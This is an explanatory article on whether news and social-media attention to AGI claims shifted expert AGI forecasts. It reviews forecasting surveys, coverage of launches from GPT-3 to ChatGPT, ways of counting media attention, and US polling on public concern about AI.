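# Media and social-media attention to AGI claims and its effect on expert forecasts

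## What it would mean for media attention to move expert forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can do. Researchers, forecasters and company executives publish estimates of when it will arrive, usually called timelines. A timeline is most often a single year, by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance AGI will have arrived.

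AGI timelines shortened a great deal after 2020. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours reviewed five groups of experts and forecasters and found that every group had moved its estimates earlier. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the typical estimate fell from about fifty years away to about five. Over the same years, AI launches drew surges of news coverage and online discussion, most of all the launch of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. This attention may have caused experts to shorten their forecasts. Alternatively, both the attention and the forecasts may have responded to advances in the technology, and only the general public may have taken its view of AGI from the news.

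Amplification is the spread of a claim or demonstration, through news and social media, beyond the people who first saw it. The claim doesn't have to be new. On August 31, 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, and the post drew more than 1.5 million views. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) compared the post with Musk's April 2024 forecast that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Musk had in effect postponed the date by two years.

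### Milestones and their wording

AGI has no agreed test, so each survey or platform uses its own. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help could do any task to a higher standard than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both milestones, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to exclude work such as jury service, where being human is the qualification.

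Researchers forecast FAOL decades later than HLMI, although the two questions sound nearly identical. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put the HLMI question to 1,714 researchers in 2023 and the FAOL question to 774. The combined forecasts reached a 50% probability in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found a gap of more than sixty years.

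Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but they suggest some possible causes. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question follows questions about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher), and thinking through real jobs may make people more cautious. Some respondents may also have pictured companies actually replacing their staff, despite the instructions. Whatever the cause, a journalist could accurately report either "2047" or "2116" from the same survey.

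One label can also cover different tests. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses HLMI to mean "human-level machine intelligence" and sets a lower bar, requiring machines only to outdo the median paid worker on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The Metaculus question has four conditions, one of which requires robotic skills. 80,000 Hours considers this test too strict because robotics lags behind, but also too lax because a system could pass without being able to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas. When two forecasts rest on different tests, some or all of the difference between them may come from the wording, so a shift is evidence about the forecasters only if the question stayed the same.

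### Whose forecasts, and how often

Data on the general public comes mostly from opinion polls, which more often measure how people feel about AI than when they expect a milestone. The one regular source of public forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys about 1,400 members of the US public alongside its experts. Most of them are especially engaged participants from earlier research, so they probably follow AI more closely than the average newspaper reader, although the organizers reweight their answers to match the national population.

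AI Impacts surveys machine-learning researchers, who build and study the systems in question, and finds them through their publications. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted at two leading conferences, or 21%, responded to the 2016 survey. The 2023 survey drew 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. Half of the respondents name the year in which a milestone reaches a given probability, and half give the probability for a given year. In 2023, the first method put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The published forecast gives the two methods equal weight.

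The larger problem with using these surveys to study media effects is their spacing. The second came six years after the first, and the third came a year later. Any effect the language model GPT-3 had on opinion in 2020 falls within the six-year gap, so researchers can't use these surveys alone to separate it from other changes in that period.

Forecasters on platforms and in tournaments make predictions about many subjects and build up a track record. Metaculus lets users revise a forecast at any time until a question closes. It combines the standing forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in August 2020 and had attracted 1,499 forecasters by early 2025. Such a record can show movement within days of an event, which an occasional survey can't. But as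 80,000 Hours points out, the people who answer seem unusually interested in AI.

Tournaments more often rely on superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political events. LEAP also includes them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes it as a three-year project. LEAP sends out questions every month and can ask the same people the same question again. Its "experts" are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, so they are not an exact substitute for the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys.

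### Four explanations

Suppose an AI launch fills the news, and expert forecasts made afterwards put AGI several years sooner than earlier forecasts did. Several explanations would fit both facts, but each has different implications for what else should be true.

Media coverage itself may have changed experts' forecasts. If so, forecasts should follow the volume of coverage even when it doesn't match technical progress. They should jump after a widely covered launch that was technically modest, and stay the same after an advance that the press missed. Experts who read more of the news should change their forecasts more, and some of the change should fade as coverage declines.

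Media attention may have moved expert forecasts in late 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Wiblin recalls that OpenAI's GPT-5 was on trend in capabilities but that the public saw it as a flop, in a period when many experts' timelines were getting longer. Wiblin thinks moods about AI have swung "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality". But the case is unclear, because experts also had technical reasons for pessimism. AI agents were unreliable that autumn, and reasoning models were not generalizing as well as people had hoped.

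A second possibility is that new information about what AI systems can do separately caused both the coverage and the changes in forecasts. If so, forecasts should follow measured performance whether or not anyone reports it. They should change most for the skills that improved, and people with early access to a model should change theirs before its launch. Two equally large advances should affect forecasts equally, even if one is more famous.

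In early 2026, for example, Ajeya Cotra raised a forecast of AI progress and gave test results as the reason. Cotra works at METR, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured in the time a human expert would need. In Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), Cotra looks back at a January forecast that by December AI would succeed half the time at software tasks of about 24 hours. The best model was then rated at around five hours. By February a new model was rated at around twelve, and Cotra raised the year-end guess to more than a hundred. The twelve-hour figure is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours), but the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra could inspect these results directly, though the stated reason for the update may leave out some of what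 influenced it.

It is hard to tell these two accounts apart using surveys alone. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several rival systems came out between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys. Grace and colleagues note that the same period also saw two widely publicized open letters on AI safety and the first moves toward regulation. Because capability and publicity rose together, a before-and-after comparison captures the effects of both.

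Coverage might also have changed who was forecasting. This is a composition effect: the group's median moves although nobody in it has changed their mind. A worked example from Metaculus shows how easily it happens:

- On the first day Alex gives an event 80% and Bailey gives it 60%, so the community prediction is 70%.
- On the second day Cedar joins at 20%, and the median drops to 60%.
- Bailey withdraws after the third day, which leaves Alex and Cedar and a prediction of 50%.

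The forecast has fallen by twenty points, though no one has revised their prediction. News could plausibly cause this on a real question. The site's front page favors questions with recent comments and many new predictions, so a week with a lot of AI news may bring the AGI question to users who would otherwise have missed it. If that explains the shift, the number of forecasters should rise sharply when the median shifts, newcomers' forecasts should differ from those of veterans, and people who answered both before and after should hardly have changed their forecasts.

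LEAP allows that last check, at least for a recent period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with answers from the same people nine months later. Respondents rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale that runs up to 10. The average rose by 0.20 among experts, 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.07 among the public. So individuals did change their minds, and the group with the least specialist knowledge of AI or forecasting changed least. That fits rather poorly with a simple story in which headlines drive beliefs, although the question was about impact rather than a date.

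Lastly, changes in forecasts may themselves have become news. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected an AI able to replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Their reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Nine days later, the news site Defense One reported in the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

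When the media cover a prominent forecast, other experts read the stories, and some will revise their own forecasts. If this feedback loop matters, coverage should rise after a prominent forecast even in weeks without a new model, and forecasts should cluster more tightly than the forecasters' separate evidence would justify. Metaculus guards against a small version of this problem by hiding the community prediction when a question first opens, so that the earliest answers do not anchor later ones. After that, users see the community prediction unless they choose to hide it.

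All of these could operate at once, and after ChatGPT they probably did to some degree. What needs settling is how much each contributed.

### A media effect need not be a mistake

A computer vision researcher who does not follow language models might read an accurate newspaper report that a language model can now write working software, and then forecast AGI five years earlier than before. This is a media effect, because the forecast would not have changed without the article, but it may also be a sensible response to a real advance. Evidence that coverage reached experts is therefore not evidence that hype misled them. An expert who never reads a newspaper can also be misled, for example by a company's carefully chosen demonstration.

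Bayes' rule gives one way to identify where the mistake would lie. Under the rule, a forecaster should multiply the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, which is how much more probable that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI within ten years a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and a new demonstration has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 4, or about 27%. Reading two more articles about the same demonstration should not change the forecast. A forecaster who treats all three articles as fresh evidence multiplies by 1.5 three times and arrives at about 46%. The rise from 20% to 27% is learning, so a charge of hype would have to be about the further 19 points, which come from repetition. Exaggerated reporting would cause a similar error by making the likelihood ratio seem larger than it is.

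Critics of AI hype mostly criticize companies and the press. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, repeats his line from 2023 that "few things I have ever seen have been more hyped than generative AI". Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complains that the media too rarely separate what insiders are in a position to know from what they are guessing. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argue that in the summer of 2026 AI companies showed off feats of hacking and mathematics, that the media reported them prominently, and that the feats looked less impressive once specialists had examined them. Other well-known critics of AI hype include the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the sociologist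 Alex Hanna, who wrote a book on the subject with Bender. Even if these critics are right about the coverage, that does not show whether it led any forecaster to change a date.

When Benjamin Todd published an article in March 2025 giving AGI a significant chance of arriving by 2030, many readers accused Todd of buying into the hype of AI executives. Todd thinks most forecasts erred in the opposite direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts for the following 18 months with what happened, and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts were somewhat closer but also too slow, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, by a little. The starkest example is from mathematics, where the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024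 was that AI would not solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054, but Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

This counts against the claim that hype misled experts, because forecasters swayed by publicity should have erred on the early side. It doesn't show whether coverage reached them. If it did, it may have made forecasts that were too slow more accurate. Todd's scores also come from questions that have already been resolved, such as those about benchmark results and company revenue. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that experts have no track record on the date of AGI itself, which makes it difficult to judge how well calibrated they are.

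## How a model launch becomes a surge of coverage

Most well-known AI launches of the early 2020s reached the public in a similar way. A company announced a system and published selected results. Staff and early users posted about it, a few of their examples spread widely, and reporters wrote about those examples. Commentators then argued over what the system meant. By then, people were often repeating claims about AGI that weren't in the company's announcement. Some launches skipped steps or started partway through the sequence, and the amount of attention varied enormously.

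### GPT-3, July 2020

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in late May 2020, but the excitement came in mid-July. Chen and Chokshi (2020), in the podcast *16 Minutes on the News #37*, note that OpenAI had only recently given outsiders private access to the technology. An expert who read the paper in May already knew the published results, so if they changed their forecast in July, they were responding either to the attention or to what early users had found.

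GPT-3 users posted what they made. Sharif Shameem, a startup founder, got the model to generate computer code, and his post went viral, according to Analytics India Magazine's *GPT-3 Has Weaknesses And Makes Silly Mistakes*. Others used it to power a search engine, build a design plug-in and write an essay about GPT-3. The audience was still fairly narrow. Delip Rao writes in *GPT-3 and a Typology of Hype* that GPT-3 went viral "at least in Tech Twitter" over a weekend, while many researchers, including Rao, posted to calm expectations.

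The examples that spread were the good ones. The data scientist Max Woolf had GPT-3 write humorous tweets and estimated that 30–40% were usable, against 5–10% with its predecessor, GPT-2. As Woolf pointed out in a passage that Willison (2020) quoted on July 18, this still meant that 60–70% failed, and people who saw only the posted tweets had no way of knowing that. Many skeptics couldn't run their own tests either. In early August, Synced (2020) reported that Gary Marcus had repeatedly asked OpenAI for access and had not received it.

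On July 19 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much". He added that the model still made silly mistakes and was only an early glimpse of what AI would do. Tech Brew (2020) reported the remark the next day alongside the latest demonstrations. A count of articles about GPT-3 would therefore include his warning about hype along with the praise.

### Gato and LaMDA, May and June 2022

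In May 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI lab, presented Gato as a "generalist agent", a single network that could perform more than 600 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind did not say that Gato was AGI or would soon become it. The AGI claim about Gato began with a skeptical opinion piece, The Next Web's *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI* (May 13, 2022), which argued that such systems made AGI look further off.

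Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, replied on Twitter on May 14: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In the rest of the thread, which The Next Web reprinted, he wrote that models still had to become bigger, safer, more efficient and faster, with better memory, and that solving these problems "is what will deliver AGI". He was taking a side in a dispute about research methods and gave no date for AGI.

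As outlets repeated the claim, a personal opinion about how to reach AGI turned into a company's announcement that AGI was near. According to the summary in Slashdot's *DeepMind Unveils 'Gato' AI*, The Independent reported a lead DeepMind researcher's claim that human-level AI was close. The headline in the Australian trade magazine B&T attributed the claim to DeepMind itself, although the article reported that de Freitas saw a lot of work ahead.

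Rebuttals spread the quotation further. Marcus devoted the first issue of a newsletter to it, arguing that Gato was as unreliable as earlier systems. O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* describes itself as one of a "wave of responses" to the tweet.

A month later, in June 2022, the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, had come to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. The story did not follow a product launch. None of the AGI milestones that forecasters use include sentience, but *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) observes that the press sometimes stretches "AGI" to cover consciousness. Some readers may therefore have taken the LaMDA story as news about AGI.

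### ChatGPT and the spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and this time anyone could try it. It had over a million users within days. *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, an analysis by the Columbia Journalism Review's research center, found that online news coverage did not pick up much until January and February 2023. In those months BuzzFeed said it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft built a related chatbot into its search engine Bing, and Google announced a rival called Bard. Television stations, led by the business channel CNBC, began to run chatbot stories almost daily at about the same time. Much of the coverage people remember as the ChatGPT surge was therefore about companies competing with one another, weeks after the chatbot's abilities had become public.

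In February users also began publishing strange conversations with Bing's chatbot. The New York Times ran one under a headline quoting the chatbot as saying it wanted to be alive. Jenna Burrell, research director at Data & Society, told CJR that such stories wrongly credited a tool with thinking and knowing. Such a transcript is weak evidence of a model's capabilities, because a program trained on human writing can produce a statement like that whether or not it can do anything new.

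Talk of AGI surrounded GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. People had been speculating about the model on Twitter for months, and one viral post claimed it had 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. Futurism reported Altman's complaint that OpenAI had no AGI "and that's sort of what's expected of us".

The big stories that spring were about warnings over AI. An open letter in March called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. At the start of May, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. At the end of the month, leading figures in the field signed a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. CJR's *Q&A* (2023) explains that the statement was so short because the signatories didn't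 necessarily agree on what form the threat would take. On June 8, a researcher at the University of Nottingham searched the news database Nexis for articles on AI and "existential risk" and found more than 2,000. The same day, Fortune (2023) reported that Altman had told an audience in India that AI was "wildly overhyped in the short term".

These warnings contributed to the feedback loop between experts and the press, because they made the views of experts such as Hinton news that other researchers would read.

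### What the coverage said

Company announcements shaped AI coverage well before ChatGPT. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets for the Reuters Institute's 2018 report *An Industry-Led Debate*, and found that nearly 60% of the articles concerned new industry products, announcements or initiatives. Industry also supplied 33% of the people and organizations cited, almost twice the share from universities, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. The same team concluded in a companion analysis that British coverage tended to present AI as a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a set of technologies that could solve nearly any problem.

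News coverage mentioned danger more often after ChatGPT launched. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after the launch. The share of articles with wording about danger or risk rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two readers classified 200 sentences with such wording from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences (35% for one reader, 31% for the other) and about two thirds of the later ones (64% and 67.5%). Some of these sentences were about specific harms such as fraud, but mentions of broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled. Quotations and references to people in leadership positions became more common too.

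*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a calmer press. In a sample of 24,827 English-language articles from 703 outlets, a language model classified 66% as neutral in tone and 28% as positive. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because this study scored the tone of whole articles and included press releases, which are rarely negative. Articles about regulation and security, where warnings would appear, were neutral to negative.

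More recent studies cast doubt on the idea that quality newspapers simply promoted AI. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek and colleagues (2026) found that three leading US dailies were mostly cautious in tone and paid more attention to present uses than to speculative futures. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in The New York Times, the Dutch daily de Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo. All three papers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. Magalhães thinks this still served the interests of large technology companies.

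The tone of coverage also varies by region. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to classify articles from 12 news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They estimate that a North American article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 13–15% in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were more negative still, with a 41% chance. North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary message, though adjusting for the general difference in tone removed two thirds of that gap. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, which compares six countries, finds that the press in each emphasizes different risks.

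Carma, which sells media analysis, examined 12,000 articles from 2025 and found that chief executives were the most visible and most consistently positive commentators on AI, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. Overall, 57% of the coverage was positive.

None of these studies measures whether an article makes AGI seem near, which is what matters for a forecast. Tone is a poor substitute for that measure. An article warning that AI could wipe out humanity is very negative, but it assumes AI will become extremely powerful, so it could shorten a reader's timeline more than a cheerful article about chatbots in banking. The sense of inevitability that Magalhães and Smit describe is probably closer to the relevant message, though a reader could think AGI is inevitable and still expect it to take fifty years.

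### How to count attention

The most common measure is the number of news articles that contain a keyword. Researchers get these counts from databases such as GDELT, which monitors online news around the world, or from Media Cloud, Factiva and ProQuest. The counts are easy to produce for any day or week, but they depend heavily on what goes into them:

- **Irrelevant matches.** Piper and Pearman's search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" returned 48,201 articles. Only 8,924 of them were really about AI, and some were about Air India.
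- **Press releases.** Two distributors of company announcements, PR Newswire and Business Wire, supplied 3,076 of the articles collected by Xian and colleagues, or about one in eight.
- **Copies.** Ryazanov and colleagues discarded 4,827 complete or near-complete duplicates from an initial 15,539 articles. Removing them makes sense for a study of what journalists wrote, but a republished article does reach additional readers.
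- **Missing outlets.** The same study left out sites that require a subscription, including The New York Times and The Washington Post, which researchers may read more than they read the Daily Mirror.

An article count also gives a front-page investigation the same weight as a two-paragraph item that nobody opened. Engagement data (likes, shares and comments) partly correct for this. The analytics company NewsWhip counted more than 17 million engagements with articles about AI in the first five months of 2023, compared with 15.8 million in all of 2022 (Corzo, 2023, *The narratives shaping Artificial Intelligence discourse in 2023*). These figures favor stories that provoke a reaction and miss people who read an article without liking, sharing or commenting on it.

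Google Trends shows how often people search for a term relative to its own peak, so it measures curiosity rather than exposure to news. Still, the GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search* found that searches for ChatGPT closely tracked articles mentioning it, apart from one early spike in the articles. Estimates that convert the index into numbers of searches are less reliable. 24/7 Wall St. (2023) published a marketing blog's estimate that US searches for "AI" rose from 7.9 million in January 2022 to a record 42 million in May 2023, an increase of about 430%, but the same article puts the growth over 18 months at 825%.

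Counts of social-media posts respond fastest to a launch and show the scale of the change most clearly. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024), which analyzed 6.8 million tweets in 14 languages, found only modest discussion of generative AI tools in 2020 and 2021. Activity rose when OpenAI released the image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, but no tool exceeded about 10,000 tweets a day until ChatGPT, which drew between 10,000 and 100,000.

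Some of this activity evidently came from cryptocurrency promoters taking advantage of a popular subject. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) compared the vocabulary of tweets about AI before and after ChatGPT's release. Excluding the names of AI tools, the most distinctive words before the release included "data", "technology" and "machine". Afterwards they included "memecoins" and "binance", the name of a cryptocurrency exchange. Attention is also very concentrated. Corzo found that Elon Musk's account produced most of the top tweets about AI in early 2023, and one of them drew over 191,000 engagements, more than twice as many as the year's most popular news article on AI.

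All these measures describe the general public or the press. Machine-learning researchers might read quite different things, and none of the counts shows how much of the coverage they saw.

### Coverage of AGI is a small part of coverage of AI

Ryazanov and colleagues searched 18 of the world's most visited news sites and found 15 articles that mentioned AGI in the six months before ChatGPT's release and 100 in the six months after. That is a nearly sevenfold increase, but overall AI coverage grew almost as fast, from an average of 132 articles a month to 842, so the share that mentioned AGI stayed at about 1.9%. (The paper's abstract calls the overall rise tenfold, but its counts show a little over sixfold.) Fifteen articles is very few for a period that included the LaMDA story and the aftermath of Gato.

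After ChatGPT's release, there was much more news about AI of every kind, but AGI made up the same small fraction of it. This weakens the version of the media hypothesis in which ChatGPT set off a wave of articles specifically about AGI, since that should have raised AGI's share.

Counting uses of the term misses articles that raise the idea without naming it. In *"AI" discourse as misinformation*, Kaiser used Media Cloud data from November 2020 to November 2023 to show that US journalists typically write just "AI", whether they mean a chatbot or a hypothetical machine as capable as a person. Kaiser argues that readers draw on films and fiction to interpret the term, so an article about a chatbot can leave them thinking of AGI. This is plausible for the general public but less so for machine-learning researchers, who know the difference.

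### When attention peaked

The highest point depends on what is being counted.

| What was counted | Period examined | Peak or surge |
|---|---|---|
| Online articles mentioning ChatGPT (GDELT Project) | First weeks after launch | Brief peak on December 7, 2022; steady growth from January 4, 2023 |
| Articles on companies' AI development (Xian and colleagues) | November 2022 to November 2023 | Weeks of February 12 and 19, 2023 |
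| Articles on AI regulation and security (Xian and colleagues) | November 2022 to November 2023 | Week of May 7, 2023 |
| Engagement with articles about AI (Corzo) | January to May 2023 | Hinton's departure from Google, early May 2023 |
| US searches for "AI" (24/7 Wall St.) | 2004 to mid-2023 | May 2023 |

The largest surge between 2020 and 2023 ran from about February to May 2023, with one high point after the Bing and Bard announcements and another around Hinton's resignation and a White House meeting with technology executives. No single day stands out on every measure. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* covers 141,509 articles about ChatGPT from the two years after its launch and describes an initial burst driven by novelty, then steadier attention.

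Coverage peaked between two and five months after ChatGPT's release, so the release date is a poor proxy for the peak. Any forecasts that shortened in the first days of December 2022 did so before most of the articles appeared, and any that shortened in the spring or summer of 2022 did so while mainstream coverage was still slight. A change between February and May 2023 would best match the timing of the coverage, but GPT-4 came out during those months and could also explain it.

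## What the surges did to public perception

Americans became much more worried about AI in the months when coverage peaked in 2023. They have also heard more about AI each year and used it more. It is harder to tell whether they came to expect AGI sooner, because people can worry about deepfakes while thinking AGI is a century away, or expect AGI next year and look forward to it.

### Concern jumped once, and awareness rose steadily

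Pew Research Center (2026) has asked US adults in six surveys whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives Pew's figures on how much people have heard or read about AI and whether they use ChatGPT.

| % of US adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
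|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| More excited than concerned | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Have heard or read "a lot" about AI | – | 26 | 33 | 40 | 47 | 48 |
| Use ChatGPT | – | – | 18 | 23 | 34 | 44 |

Some of the question wording changed. The 2021 question on concern described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks. Until 2025 people were asked whether they had ever used ChatGPT, and in 2026 whether they ever use it. The 2026 figures for awareness and use come from a February survey of 5,119 people, and those for concern from a June survey of 3,488.

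Nearly all of the rise in concern came between two surveys with identical wording. The first ran from December 12 to 18, 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Most of the news coverage was still to come, and concern was only one point higher than a year earlier. By the second survey, of 11,201 people from July 31 to August 6, 2023, coverage had peaked and concern had risen another 14 points. So the jump followed the news more closely than it followed the release. But GPT-4 also came out between the two surveys, and millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time.

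Concern then stayed flat for three years while AI systems improved enormously, which suggests that it doesn't simply track what AI can do. People may have formed an opinion when AI first became big news and then kept it. That can't be true of everyone, though, because the flat average hides opposite trends among younger and older adults. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, concern among adults under 30 rises from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it falls from 59% to 47%.

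The share of people who had heard a lot about AI grew by seven points in each of the three surveys after December 2022, with no extra jump in the year of the surge. Greater awareness does not explain the rise in concern. According to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, 47% of people who had heard a lot about AI were mostly concerned in August 2023, compared with 58% of those who had heard a little. If people had only moved from the second group to the first and taken on its views, average concern would have fallen slightly. Instead, concern rose by 16 points in the first group and 19 points in the second.

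A change in what people heard about AI could produce that pattern, and Ryazanov and colleagues found that the news presented AI as a source of danger more often after ChatGPT's release. But the pattern would look the same if people had learned from their own experience that AI was more powerful than they had thought.

The Reuters Institute has surveyed people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US, but its series began in 2024, too late to capture the first surge. YouGov conducted the second round in June and July 2025 with about 2,000 people in each country. The Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that the share of people who had ever used a standalone system such as ChatGPT rose from 40% to 61% in a year, and weekly use rose from 18% to 34%. It also found that awareness was almost universal.

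### Reading about AI or using it

People who tried ChatGPT may have changed their views because of what they saw it do rather than because of the news. But in July 2023 only 18% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT, and 27% had heard nothing about it. If only users had changed their minds, the share of them who were mostly concerned would have had to rise by nearly 80 points to raise concern by 14 points across the whole population. Some people had used similar technology elsewhere, such as in Bing, and others will have heard about it from friends who used it. Even so, direct use is unlikely to account for most of the change.

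Differences by age support this. Between December 2022 and August 2023, concern rose by 16 points among people aged 65 and over and by 13 points among those under 30. Gottfried and colleagues found that even in February 2026, only 23% of the older group used chatbots, compared with 66% of the younger group.

Using AI does not seem to push opinion in a consistent direction. The share of US adults using ChatGPT more than doubled after 2023, while overall concern about AI stayed flat. Chatbot use is high among both adults under 30 (66%) and Asian Americans (70%), but the two groups have different expectations. Among adults under 30, 48% expect AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years and 14% expect a positive effect. Among Asian Americans, 24% expect a negative effect and 30% a positive one.

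The most direct comparison of reading about AI and experience with it comes from the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies moral attitudes toward animals and AI. Its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asks people how often they read or watch material about AI and what contact they have had with it. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares answers collected in late 2024 from a nationally representative sample of 1,099 US adults and from 1,510 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The Prolific group read and watched more about AI, was more likely to have talked with a robot or an AI (64%, compared with 29% of the national sample), and felt less threatened by AI.

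Pauketat and colleagues then estimated how much each difference between the groups contributed to the gap in perceived threat. People with more exposure to AI material tended to feel less threatened, while people with more experience with AI tended to feel more threatened. This is the opposite of what we would expect if coverage frightened people and use reassured them.

However, this is weak evidence against a media effect. The question about exposure covers films, comics, product descriptions and journal papers as well as news. People who like technology also probably choose to read more about it. The list of experiences is just as mixed, and includes reading a book about the ethics of AI and seeing someone abuse a robot in a video. Factors outside the model also accounted for most of the gap between the two groups.

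Reading about AI and using it are becoming harder to separate, because some people now get their news from chatbots. Press Gazette reports that the share who do so weekly rose from 7% to 10% worldwide between 2025 and 2026, though it did not rise in the UK or the US. In 2023 this overlap was probably too small to matter.

### Experiments with headlines

An experiment can separate the effect of the news from everything else that happens during a surge, because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. The groups then differ only by chance in their knowledge and use of AI, so any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the reading.

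Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in the UK, all in the second study, and the rest were in the US. A control group saw no headlines. Every other participant saw five, with their opening text, on one of three themes: AI as a threat to human existence, the harm AI does now, or its benefits. The headlines came from real articles, which Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in theme but not in writing quality.

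Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Those who had read about existential threats gave higher ratings to catastrophic outcomes than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the difference was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

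A quarter of a point is a small shift, but participants read only five headlines, far fewer than people see over months of coverage. By 2024 most of them had presumably seen such warnings already, which would reduce the effect of five more. On the other hand, people outside an experiment can skip alarming stories about AI, and they also see positive ones. The experiments therefore show that news can change what people believe AI could do, but they can't be scaled up to estimate how much of the 14-point rise in concern came from the news.

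Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias and misinformation. They found no consistent sign that it does, and participants in every group thought the immediate harms were more likely than the catastrophic ones. This suggests that much of the concern in the Pew surveys has little to do with AGI. In the August 2023 survey, for example, 53% of Americans thought AI was doing more to hurt than to help people keep their personal information private.

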